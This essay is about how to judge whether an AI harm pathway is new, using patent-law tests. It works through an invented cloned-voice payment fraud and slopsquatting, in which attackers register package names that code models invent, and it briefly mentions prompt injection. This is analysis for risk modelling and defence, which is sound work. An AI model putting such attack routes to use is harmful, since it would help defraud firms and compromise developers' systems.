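# When an AI harm pathway is new and when it restates a known one

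## What a harm pathway is, and what it means to call one new

A harm pathway is a sequence of steps by which an actor, or an AI system acting without direction, harms a target. Researchers, AI developers and public bodies list such pathways to decide what to test for and defend against. These lists overlap a good deal. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make this observation about the AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anyone adding an entry to such a list has to decide whether it describes a new pathway or restates a known one. A description is a restatement if it counts, under some stated rule, as the same pathway as one already known. The decision depends on which earlier descriptions the person compares it with and which differences they count.

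### The parts of a pathway

The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers trace how a single fault could grow into an accident. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers do the same, using scenarios that break the route from a model's capability to a real-world harm into discrete, measurable steps. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses three dimensions: the actor, the target and the "vector", which is the sequence of events that turns a threat into a harm. Other features mostly follow from these. For instance, the level of defence depends on the target, and an analyst can infer the attacker's intent from the actor and the vector.

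Three dimensions are enough for sorting attacks, but judging whether a pathway is new requires describing the vector in more detail. A fuller description has six parts: an actor, the means (tools and skills), the steps in order, a bottleneck, a target and the harm. An element is any single component of a described pathway, such as one tool or one step.

The actor does not have to be a person. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the common phrase "threat modelling" because it implies that somebody is making a threat, and some AI risks have no clear threat actor.

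A bottleneck is the cost, or the scarce skill, resource or cooperation, that limits how often people use a pathway or who can use it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to any stage of an attack that poses significant hurdles for the attacker, such as finding a software flaw unknown to the manufacturer, which can take an expert months. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under that framework, a step is a bottleneck if it takes at least a tenth of the attack's estimated resources.

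The bottleneck is worth listing separately from the steps because it can disappear while the steps stay the same. Murray and colleagues model the yearly damage from a type of attack using the number of actors who try it, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, and the damage from each success. A tool that makes the hard step easy can greatly increase the first two quantities while barely changing the written description of the attack.

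### An invented example

The following case and its variants are invented. A fraudster phones a clerk in a firm's finance department, poses as the director, asks for a payment and then supplies the account details. The clerk pays and the firm loses the money. The means are a telephone and a talent for impersonation. The talent is the bottleneck, since few people can pass for a particular director in conversation. The firm's standing defence is for the clerk to call the director back on a known number before paying.

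Each variant changes one part of this known route.

| Part changed | Known route | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A human fraudster makes the call | An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, makes the calls with no human operator |
| Target | The request goes to a clerk | The request goes to the firm's AI payment agent |
| Bottleneck | The fraud needs a skilled impersonator | A cloned voice replaces the impersonator |
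| Order of steps | The account details follow the request | The fraudster plants false account details before requesting any payment |

### Pathways and incidents

A pathway is a type of route to harm, and an incident is one occasion on which a person or system follows it. If the director fraud costs forty firms money in a week, there are forty incidents and one pathway, at least under any rule that treats a change of victim as trivial.

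The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI systems, records each incident separately from the documents about it. In 2024 it held more than 3,000 reports covering just over 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets out the current rules for editors, gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates the obstruction, editors add the regulator's notice to the existing record instead of opening a new one. Counting headlines would therefore greatly overstate the number of incidents, and would overstate the number of harm pathways even more.

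A pathway can also exist before it has led to any incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses the term "AI hazard" for events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. People who search for overlooked pathways are mostly looking for ones that haven't yet caused an incident, so counting past incidents cannot show whether they have found one.

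### New to the world, or new to a list

A reference set is the collection of earlier descriptions that an analyst compares a candidate pathway against. A pathway is new to the world if nobody has used or described it before. No one can check that directly, but an analyst can check whether the pathway is missing from a particular reference set, which is a much weaker finding.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) shows that a harm can be missing from existing taxonomies but already familiar to ordinary users. Its researchers built a taxonomy of AI harms from social media posts, with twelve broad categories and 47 narrower ones, and compared it with existing taxonomies. The broad categories were largely familiar, but some of the narrower ones were harms that the established frameworks miss. The researchers found these harms because users were already complaining about them in public.

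Known harms can also look new on a larger scale when they are compared with a list that has a different scope. OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, has a top ten for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Researchers compared a large collection of AI incidents with that list, and 2,394 of them, more than a third of those labelled, fell outside it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) attributes this to keyword searches that had collected almost anything that mentioned AI. The incidents outside the list included facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. These harms were already known, and they were missing from the list because it covers weaknesses in language models.

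Reference sets also grow, so a claim of novelty needs a date as well as a reference set. In April 2025 Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of the ways AI agents fail. It sorted the harms into novel and existing, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Microsoft revised the taxonomy a year later, in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). By then anything the first version had labelled novel was already published, and a second team reporting it would have been restating it.

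### Why the matching rule fixes the count

A matching rule determines whether two descriptions are of the same pathway. Changing the rule changes how many pathways count as new, even when nobody has learned anything about the world.

The number of pathways depends on which differences count as making a pathway new. To choose scenarios for AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combined lists of actors, targets and vectors from existing taxonomies and arrived at 560 possible combinations. That total is consistent with five grades of attacker, sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure and seven types of attack (5 × 16 × 7 = 560). If a change of target alone never makes a new pathway, the 560 become 35. If a change of attacker makes no difference either, seven remain. Anyone who reports finding new pathways has to choose between these ways of counting. Murray and colleagues did not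 have to, because they wanted a representative sample. They discarded implausible combinations, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets, and kept the most salient of the rest.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 classes of AI threat with the insurance on offer. They concede that the number of classes partly reflects how finely their source catalogues divide threats. Two of the classes are prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks an AI system, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides that text in a document or web page. For insurance purposes the two almost always occur together. Leung and colleagues kept them separate because underwriters refer to the catalogues that list them separately, and because two threats that look alike to a security engineer can fall under different policies.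 Those are good reasons for an insurer, but a team deciding what to test might be equally justified in merging the two classes.

Whether two pathways count as the same depends largely on the level of abstraction, or how much detail their descriptions keep, which is set before anyone applies a rule. With less detail, more pathways match. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) separates a threat model from the narrower risk scenarios that fall under it. "AI raises the abilities of cybersecurity experts" is a threat model. In one scenario under it, an expert with a personal grudge builds malware on a par with Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and attacks a reactor. Similarly, the invented fraud is the same pathway as passing a forged cheque if both are described as theft by deception, but it matches nothing that has ever happened if the description includes the clerk's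 name and the wording of the call.

No level of detail is neutral for judging whether two harm pathways are the same. Murray and colleagues split a scenario into steps until an expert can estimate each one, and stop when splitting further would add more error than it removes. That rule is sensible for estimating risk, but it has no particular bearing on sameness, and every extra step is another place where two descriptions can differ.

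### What each error costs

An analyst who calls a known pathway new wastes effort testing a route that existing tests already cover. The opposite mistake leaves a new pathway untested, because people assume the existing tests cover it.

The waste matters because testers are scarce. Experts at a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation both lack resources and will struggle to keep up with evolving risks. Attention is also scarce, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that focusing on spectacular possibilities, such as an AI system breaking unaided into a fully patched and well-defended network, can hide how AI is changing the techniques attackers use every day.

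Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide a small example of the opposite error. They found that evaluations of AI hacking skill concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected other phases of an attack. On their own set of 50 challenges, an early-2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, succeeded at 6.25% of the exploitation tasks and 40% of those that involved avoiding detection and attribution. A tester who looked only at exploitation would have missed what the model did best, though the model is long out of date and the numbers are small.

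Suppose testing a candidate pathway takes resources *C* and would avert a loss *L*, measured in the same units, if the candidate really is a separate route. If the probability that it is separate is *p*, testing is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. When *L* is twenty times *C*, for example, testing is justified if the probability exceeds 5%. For severe harms, this favours using the word "new" generously. But the calculation considers only one candidate at a time. On a fixed budget, each needless test displaces another, so *C* must also include the value of what the displaced test would have found. Padding a list with hundreds of near-duplicates therefore raises *C* for every entry on it.

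### Published criteria, and seven answers

A non-exhaustive search of preprints and the wider web found no published criterion specifically for deciding when two AI harm pathways are the same.

The closest rule is the one Atherton and McGregor give for incidents. If a source describes the same event as an existing record, the editor adds the source to that record. If it describes a distinct event that involves the same AI system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms, the editor may class the event as a "variant". An event that differs meaningfully in actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm becomes a new incident. The rule works for an archive, but it transfers poorly to pathways. Two otherwise identical frauds that use different voice-cloning products would not count as variants, because the systems differ. The rule also can't classify a pathway that no one has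 used yet, because there is no event to compare.

Other published tests serve related purposes. Murray and colleagues look for scenarios that were impossible before and that language models may now make possible, but they apply this criterion loosely, as one of several aids to choosing what to model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists features that make a risk suitable for an AI developer's safety framework, including a credible pathway to extreme harm, but a risk can have all of these features and be decades old. Some fields also lack a shared vocabulary for the steps in a pathway. Cybersecurity has MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent for harmful manipulation, for loss of control over AI systems, or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

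Anyone who wants a rule therefore has to adapt one from elsewhere, and there are seven main answers to choose from.

1. Under patent law's test of anticipation, a pathway is new if no single earlier description contains every element of it.
2. Patent law's further requirement of non-obviousness yields a stricter answer: the pathway is new only if a skilled analyst who knew the earlier descriptions would not have derived it.
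3. For the keepers of a threat taxonomy such as ATT&CK, a pathway is new if it needs its own entry.
4. For a defender, it is new if existing defences do not stop it.
5. OpenAI's phrase "net new" suggests that what matters is whether the harm was out of reach without AI.
6. In formal models of attacks, which set out how each step depends on others, a pathway is new if its causal structure is different.
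7. A view from computer ethics denies that there are new kinds to find, and holds that AI produces new versions of old harms.

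## New if no single earlier description contains every element

Patent law's test of anticipation is the simplest of the seven to state. A pathway is a restatement if a single earlier description contains all its elements. The case for using this test is strong because an analyst who calls a pathway new has to list its elements, and anyone who disagrees can refute the claim by producing one document that contains them all. If they still disagree, they can go through the elements one at a time to find the one they read differently. They don't have to judge whether a difference is important, which is much harder to settle.

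The burden of proof also falls sensibly on the patent examiner, since no applicant could prove that an invention has never appeared in print. The United States Patent and Trademark Office's *2152 Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* quotes the statute, under which a person "shall be entitled to a patent unless" certain conditions hold. An examiner who wants to reject an application for lack of novelty therefore has to find the earlier source.

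### What the examiner has to find

US patent examiners follow the USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2014, last revised November 2024). They break the claim, the passage that defines what the applicant wants to protect, into elements. They give the claim its broadest reasonable interpretation, according to *2131 Anticipation*, a copy of an earlier revision of the manual's section on novelty.

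The examiner then looks for one source that contains every element. The elements must be arranged as they are in the claim, but the wording can differ, according to the annotated copy of *MPEP § 2131* from BlueIron, a patent advisory firm.

Suppose the candidate is a version of the director fraud from the previous section, in which a fraudster phones a clerk using a clone of the director's voice and obtains a payment. A report with one chapter on voice cloning and another on payment fraud mentions every element but doesn't connect them into a route, so it does not anticipate the candidate. A police bulletin on "synthetic speech in executive impersonation" could anticipate the candidate, even with no terms in common, if it describes the same call and payment.

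Let *C* be the set of elements in the candidate and *R* the reference set. The candidate is a restatement if a single description *D* in *R* contains every element of *C* (*C* ⊆ *D*), arranged in the same way. *D* may also contain other elements. The candidate is not a restatement if its elements can be found only by combining several descriptions.

Examiners may use further documents for limited purposes. BlueIron notes that an extra source can explain a term in the main one but can't expand the term's meaning. Similarly, an analyst could use a glossary to find out what a bulletin meant by "vishing" (phishing by telephone), but not to add a step that the bulletin left out.

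### Enough detail to carry out

A source anticipates an invention only if it is "enabling", which means that a person of ordinary skill in the field could combine it with what they already know and produce the invention without undue experimentation. Merely naming the invention is not enough. The USPTO's *2121 Prior Art; General Level of Operability* illustrates the rule with two plant cases. In the first, catalogues had printed colour pictures of a breeder's roses more than a year before he applied for a patent. The court held that the pictures did not put the roses in the public domain, because the catalogues lacked the grafting information other breeders needed to reproduce them. In the second, publications described a variety of cotton whose seeds were already on sale. Those publications were enabling because growers could raise the cotton from the seeds.

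Under the same rule, many vague warnings about AI don't count as earlier descriptions. A report that says only "AI could help attackers" doesn't explain how, so it cannot anticipate a detailed pathway. A short description can still be enough if whatever it leaves out is common knowledge or on sale, as the cotton seeds were. One sentence about phoning a clerk in the director's cloned voice probably enables the fraud once anyone can buy a voice-cloning tool.

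A source can be enabling without reporting a success. USPTO guidance requires no proof that the invention works, and a source can anticipate a later claim to a compound even if its author never tried to make it. Failed attempts do count against a source. In one case, a court reversed a rejection because every attempt to make the compounds by the earlier methods had failed. Otherwise, examiners presume that a source is enabling, and the applicant has to rebut this. Likewise, a speculative paper can anticipate a harm pathway even if nobody has used it, as long as the paper describes the pathway in full.

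Patent law requires inventors to publish instructions that others can follow, but people who study harm often withhold details on purpose, so this part of the rule transfers badly. If an earlier description had to include working instructions, a responsibly edited report would never count as one, and the next team to publish could claim the pathway as its own discovery. A better standard would be whether a skilled analyst could design a test of the pathway from the description. This would exclude vague claims such as "AI could help attackers" without rewarding anyone for publishing working instructions.

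### Elements that nobody wrote down

An earlier source can also disclose an element inherently, without mentioning it. The USPTO's *vILT Combined 102 and 103 Workshop* (2018), a set of training slides, gives an example involving the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin. The claim requires enough of the drug to inhibit prostaglandin synthesis. An earlier document, Martinez, teaches using indomethacin to reduce inflammation, and another document, Henley, establishes that the drug does so by inhibiting prostaglandin synthesis. Martinez therefore anticipates the claim by itself, since anyone who followed it would have used a sufficient amount. It doesn't matter if Henley came later, because it only proves what was already true of Martinez.

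In *Rosco v. Mirror Lite* (2002), included in the case notes headed *102*, the court required an unstated element to be necessarily present in the earlier description, not just probably or possibly present.

An old account of the director fraud might never mention that the clerk has authority to send money, but that element is inherent because there could be no payment without it. A later analyst could not make the fraud new by adding "a clerk with payment authority" to the description. The old account does not inherently disclose a cloned voice, because a caller who impersonates a director might instead be a good mimic. This holds even if every such caller today uses a clone, because an element is inherent only if the description entails it.

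### General and specific descriptions

Patent lawyers call a general category a genus and a particular member of it a species. An earlier species defeats a later claim to the whole genus, according to *2131.02 Genus-Species Situations*, another section of the manual. The notes in *patentability 2135* give an example from the Year 2000 problem, when computers that stored only part of the year risked misreading dates. The claim was to a system for setting a computer's clock to an offset time, and it covered records with years of two, three or four digits. An earlier system handled only two-digit years, but it still anticipated the claim because the claim included two-digit years.

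The reverse does not always hold. BlueIron's *How does the USPTO handle genus claims* (2024) quotes the manual's statement that a genus "does not always anticipate" a species within it. But an earlier source that clearly names the species does anticipate it, no matter how many other species it also names.

Broad claims that a harm pathway is new are the easiest to refute. If an analyst reports "AI-assisted impersonation of company officers" as a new pathway, one earlier account of a cloned director's voice is enough to refute the claim. An earlier warning about AI-assisted impersonation in general would not refute a claim that the cloned voice is new. But an earlier catalogue would, if it clearly listed a call to a payments clerk in the director's cloned voice, even among five hundred other frauds, and gave enough detail to be enabling.

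### Invented package names and misspelled ones

A real case shows how the rules work together. Programmers build software from packages of reusable code, which they fetch by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a legitimate package's name and waits for somebody to make that typo. AI models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these invented names and waits for people to follow the recommendation. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation introduced the term in April 2025, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.

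The comparison below treats typosquatting as the earlier description and slopsquatting as the candidate. It draws on the account of both attacks in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026).

| Element of slopsquatting | Counterpart in typosquatting | Already present? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor: anyone who can upload to a public registry | Anyone who can upload to a public registry | Yes |
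| Origin of the name: a code model invents it | The attacker alters the name of a real package | No |
| Preparation: the attacker looks for invented names in the output of models | The attacker guesses likely misspellings | No |
| Registration: the attacker uploads a malicious package under the false name | The attacker uploads a malicious package under the false name | Yes |
| Victim's mistake: trusting a model's recommendation | Mistyping a name | No |
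| Target: developers who install packages | Developers who install packages | Yes |
| Harm: the attacker's code runs on the developer's system | The attacker's code runs on the developer's system | Yes |

Typosquatting lacks three of slopsquatting's seven elements, and one missing element would have been enough to make slopsquatting new. The number of differences matters little, because all three follow from the fact that a model supplies the name, and a table with finer rows would have shown more differences.

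Whether a pathway is new also depends on how generally it is described. If the candidate is "an attacker registers a name that developers will request by mistake", it is not new, because typosquatting is an earlier example of it. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the main study of invented package names, calls the attack a "novel form" of package confusion in its abstract and a "variation" of the classical attack in its introduction. Both descriptions are accurate, since the specific route is new relative to typosquatting and the general one is old.

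#### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 code-writing models, which produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers extracted the packages that each model recommended and checked them against January 2024 lists of the names registered on PyPI and npm.

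Of 2.23 million recommended packages, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, averaged 5.2%, while the open-source models averaged 21.7%. An attacker also needs a name to recur. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

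They also counted how many single-character changes separated each invented Python name from the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were within two changes, and 48.6% needed six or more. If most had been near misses, an attacker could have guessed them by the old typosquatting methods, without consulting a model. *PackMonitor* (2026) similarly says that attackers no longer have to guess or disguise popular names when they can collect the names that models generate.

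#### Newer measurements

Newer measurements complicate that contrast a little. Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages mentioned did not exist, close to the rate for commercial models in the original study. All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were a single change away from a registered package. A typosquatter might have picked some of those names without using a model. But closeness is weak evidence of imitation, because the registries hold millions of names and many short strings are close to one of them. The 104 names are also an unusual subset, so 54 out of 104 doesn't contradict the 13.4% for invented names in general.

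Churilov's study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its November 2026 version replaces all earlier figures. Earlier versions had counted some correct code as invented packages, and the corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The counting method matters even more in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Its average Python rate across eight models, some of them very small, was 24.7% when the researchers recognised modules that come with the language and 32.3% when they didn't.

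None of these rates affects whether slopsquatting is new under the anticipation test. The table above would be the same if models invented a package name once in a million recommendations. Because the test does not weigh importance, it can establish that a route is different without showing that the difference matters.

#### The right earlier description

Typosquatting is the natural comparison, but an analyst has to check the candidate against everything in the reference set. Spracklen and colleagues mention a 2021 suggestion that code-writing models might recommend malicious or typosquatted packages. That suggestion did not explicitly cover names the model had invented, so it lacks an element of the candidate and does not anticipate it.

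An experiment by the security researcher Bar Lanyado comes much closer. According to Root.cz, he reported in March 2024 that he had registered an empty package under a name that AI models kept inventing, and that it had been downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. The package was harmless, but Spracklen and colleagues cite his work as showing that the attack was viable. When their preprint appeared in June 2024, the route was probably already a restatement under this test, and they added the first systematic measurement of it. An analyst who had compared slopsquatting only with typosquatting would have judged it new.

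### Adding a trivial detail

One objection to this test is that anyone can make a known route new by adding a detail that no earlier description contains. For example, earlier descriptions of slopsquatting probably don't specify that the attacker registers names only at weekends, so a version with that detail would pass the test.

The test requires what the legal treatise *Chapter §7.02 Anticipation* calls "strict identity" between the earlier invention and the claimed one, so no difference is too small to count. Inherent disclosure covers details that had to be there anyway, such as the clerk's authority to pay, and a broad reading of the candidate covers some changes of wording. Neither rule covers the weekend, which is a real but pointless difference.

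More serious examples raise the same problem. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a test in which the user, not the model, supplied the name of a nonexistent package, and 16 of 17 models went along with the user's request for help with it. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that an invented name appeared in AI-generated instructions for AI agents and spread to 237 code repositories as people copied the instructions. A developer who installed that package might never have asked a model for a recommendation. Each case changes an element of the route in the table. An analyst who applied the test mechanically could list three new pathways where a registry's security team might see one.

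The objection is stronger for harm pathways than for patents. An inventor who adds a detail to a claim gets a narrower patent, since the claim then covers only products or methods with that detail. Inventors therefore have a reason not to add trivial details just to make a claim new. A team compiling a list of AI harms has no such reason, and each added detail gives it another entry to call new.

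Patent law keeps the anticipation test and adds a second one. An invention that differs from every earlier source must also be non-obvious to a skilled person. In the second test, an examiner can combine sources, which the anticipation test forbids. Under the USPTO guidance, a document too vague to anticipate an invention can still help show that it was obvious. A report that AI could help attackers could therefore be considered for the little it teaches.

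## New if a skilled analyst would not have derived it

Registering invented package names only at weekends would escape anticipation, but it would fail the non-obviousness test because it would not surprise a skilled analyst who knew of slopsquatting. This analyst corresponds to patent law's "person having ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary worker who knows everything relevant in the field but has only ordinary talent.

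The test is good at removing trivial variants, but it requires people to judge what an analyst would have thought of instead of comparing documents, and they judge this badly once they have seen the answer. It is also more useful for judging a search than for planning a defence, because a pathway that fails the test can still do a great deal of harm. If a team claims to have found overlooked pathways, it makes sense to ask whether a competent analyst would have listed them anyway.

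### How courts decide what is obvious

The US Supreme Court applied this requirement in 1851, when it rejected a patent on doorknobs made of porcelain or clay instead of wood or metal because the change took no more skill than an ordinary mechanic had. Congress wrote the requirement into law in 1952, and the Court interpreted the new provision in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). Under *Graham*, a court first determines as fact what the earlier sources contain, how the claimed invention differs from them, and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field is. It then decides whether that worker would have found the difference obvious.

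The case concerned a clamp for ploughs used on rocky ground. The inventor's earlier clamp held the shank, the long arm that carries the blade, above a hinged plate, and his new one held it below. He argued that the shank could now bend along its whole length and absorb the shock of hitting a rock. The Court replied that any skilled person who wanted more bend would immediately have seen that the shank and plate should swap places. Even if the new arrangement worked better, the change was too obvious to deserve a patent.

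*KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), also available from WIPO, is closer to most AI cases because it concerned a combination of known parts. The patent claimed an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot. An earlier patent, Asano, described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot but no sensor, and another, Smith, recommended mounting the sensor on a fixed part of the pedal assembly so that its wires would not wear out. The claim was obvious because car makers were moving to computer-controlled throttles, which need such a sensor. This gave designers a reason to add one to an existing pedal, and the pivot was the most obvious fixed place to put it.

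The Court held that a combination of familiar elements, joined by known methods, is likely to be obvious if the results are predictable. It rejected a rigid version of an existing rule, which required a challenger to find a teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the sources. In the Court's view, the skilled worker is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", and can fit several documents together even if they address other problems. If a pressing problem has only a few known and predictable solutions, showing that the combination was obvious to try may be enough to show that it was obvious.

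However, a challenger cannot win just by showing that every element is old, because inventors almost always build with old parts. The challenger also needs a reason that would have led a skilled person to combine them, and under *KSR*, courts should state that reason explicitly. Without this requirement, an analyst could dismiss nearly every AI harm pathway as obvious. Telephone fraud and voice cloning are both known, but that alone doesn't make the director fraud with a cloned voice obvious. The analyst also has to explain that good impersonators are scarce and that a cloned voice can replace them. With that reason stated, the pathway is fairly easy to judge obvious.

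Some combinations of old parts pass this test. In *United States v. Adams* (1966), which *KSR* discusses, the inventor built a battery that used water instead of acid and a different pair of electrodes. The Court upheld the patent because earlier writers had warned of the risks of such electrodes and the parts worked together in an unexpected way. The counterpart in threat analysis would be an attack that works even though specialists had called it unworkable.

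### Would, not could

The European Patent Office (EPO) divides the judgment into stages to make it more objective. Under the EPO's *Guidelines for Examination*, an examiner chooses the closest earlier source, identifies the "objective technical problem" that the invention solves, and asks whether the solution would have been obvious to a skilled person starting from that source. The solution is obvious only if the earlier sources would have prompted that person, even implicitly, to make the change in the expectation of some improvement or advantage. It is not enough that they could have made it.

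Threat analysts, even more than patent examiners, need to distinguish what a skilled person could have derived from what that person would have derived. An attacker can use a telephone and a voice-cloning tool in so many ways that an analyst who asks only what was possible will judge nearly every pathway obvious.

Slopsquatting shows how the approach works. The closest earlier description is typosquatting, and the attacker's problem is getting developers to request a malicious package without waiting for a typing error. A skilled analyst in 2022 could have thought of using names invented by code-writing models. It is less clear that they would have, because an invented name is useless to an attacker unless a model keeps repeating it. Spracklen and colleagues later found that many of these names do recur. If analysts in 2022 expected the names to be random, that result was a surprise, and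 the route was arguably non-obvious. After Lanyado reported his experiment with a harmless package in March 2024, the route was easy to derive.

The verdict depends heavily on how the analyst words the problem. epi Information's *A Review of the “Problem and Solution” Approach to Inventive Step* warns that if the stated problem contains the solution, or pointers to it, the solution can look obvious when it was not. The question "How could an attacker exploit package names that models invent?" contains such pointers, since anyone who can ask it has already identified most of the pathway. The analyst should describe the attacker's goal in words somebody could have written before the candidate existed.

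### Standing patterns

Some changes are so common that patent examiners can rely on precedent instead of arguing each one from scratch. Section 2144.04 of the US examiners' manual, listed in the USPTO's *Chapter 2100 Patentability* as "Legal Precedent as Source of Supporting Rationale", includes four that resemble common changes to an attack: automating a manual activity, reordering steps, rearranging parts and duplicating parts. The usual exception is for a change that produces a new or unexpected result.

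#### Automation

Automating a manual activity is generally not enough to distinguish an invention from what came before if the result is the same. BlueIron's *How does automating a manual activity affect patentability?* (2024) illustrates this rule with *In re Venner*, in which the court held that automating a manual process with a timer and a solenoid was not a patentable difference.

An AI agent that makes the director fraud calls in place of a human fraudster fits the pattern closely, because it makes the same call to obtain the same payment. BlueIron advises inventors to show benefits beyond the convenience and speed people expect from automation, so an agent that only makes more calls would not qualify for the exception. An agent that learned from each refusal and instantly adjusted thousands of other calls might qualify, though a skilled analyst could probably have predicted that too.

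BlueIron's wording, "new or unexpected", includes results that are new but expected. This matters for AI because large-scale automation often produces such results. For example, a million automated complaints would predictably overwhelm a public office that copes with a hundred handwritten ones. Under the reasoning in *KSR*, a predictable result points towards obviousness, even if nobody has yet seen it happen.

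#### Order and arrangement

The inventor in *Graham* rearranged a plough clamp by turning over two of its parts, and the device did the same job. A fraud might be rearranged similarly by having an accomplice make the call and the fraudster send the account details, instead of the other way round. If both versions lead to the same payment in the same way, the second is a restatement.

*Anderson's-Black Rock v. Pavement Salvage* (1969), also discussed in *KSR*, bears on the order of steps. The inventor had combined a radiant-heat burner with a paving machine. The patent failed because each part worked as expected, and the two together did no more than they would have done one after the other. Similarly, planting false account details before requesting a payment is obvious if it only moves a step earlier. It would have a better claim to be new if the early step changed what the later ones achieve.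 For instance, the firm might use the false details to pay a genuine invoice, so the fraudster never has to request a payment. But even this would be obvious if a skilled fraud analyst would have foreseen it.

#### Duplication

Duplication means adding more of something already present in an attack, such as a second cloned voice posing as the company's lawyer to support the first. Two voices are more persuasive than one, as a skilled analyst would expect, so the pathway is not new. It would be new if the copies together did something that none of them could do alone and that nobody had foreseen.

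These patterns let an analyst with three hundred candidate pathways set aside the obvious repeats in an afternoon and spend the remaining time on the difficult ones. The patterns work best as presumptions that the person proposing a pathway can rebut by naming the new result.

### Hindsight

People who have just read about a clever attack tend to believe that anyone would have thought of it. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Gregory Mandel (2006) reported the first experimental evidence of this hindsight bias in patent decisions. He found that the bias distorted these decisions more than it distorted other legal judgments, and that jury instructions describing the bias and warning against it did not reduce its effect.

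*Patently Non-Obvious II* reports further experiments by Mandel, this time on the requirement for a teaching, suggestion or motivation, which the Supreme Court was about to consider in *KSR*. Courts had designed the requirement partly to guard against hindsight, according to the Congressional Research Service. Mandel found no sign that it led people to call obvious inventions non-obvious, as its critics claimed, but he couldn't show that it reduced hindsight bias either. The *Graham* inquiries did not solve the problem. He recommended keeping the requirement because the harm from hindsight was well established, while any harm from the requirement was conjectural. In *KSR*, the Court acknowledged the danger of hindsight but rejected rigid safeguards that prevent the use of common sense.

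An older experiment on a different legal question gives an idea of how large the effect can be. In Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), one group decided whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. Two other groups judged the city after a flood had happened, one of them after a warning about hindsight. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the first group said the city should hire people to tend a bridge over the coming winter. Temple University's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 57.7% of those who judged afterwards without the warning, and 56% of those who received it, found the city liable for not hiring them.

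| Group | What its members knew | Share against the city's inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | No flood had happened yet | 24% |
| Hindsight | The flood had happened | 57.7% |
| Hindsight with a warning | The flood had happened, and hindsight distorts judgment | 56% |

Knowing the outcome moved the result by almost 34 percentage points, and the warning moved it back by less than two. The effect may be a different size when people judge whether an idea was obvious rather than whether a precaution was reasonable. But Mandel also found that a warning failed in patent cases, so telling analysts to "beware of hindsight" will probably achieve little.

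Tan (2022) argues that the danger of hindsight grows when inventors move into less familiar areas of technology, and supports this with data on accepted and rejected patent applications. If the same holds for threats, reviewers are most likely to wrongly dismiss pathways from outside the usual fields, which are the ones a search for overlooked harms most needs to find. Hindsight therefore makes new pathways more likely to go untested.

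#### Evidence from outside the reviewer's head

Courts can look at what happened in the field, not only at their own sense of what was obvious. *Graham* lists commercial success, a long-felt but unsolved need, and the failure of others as evidence they may consider. If an industry had wanted a device for years and competent people had tried and failed to make it, the solution was probably not obvious.

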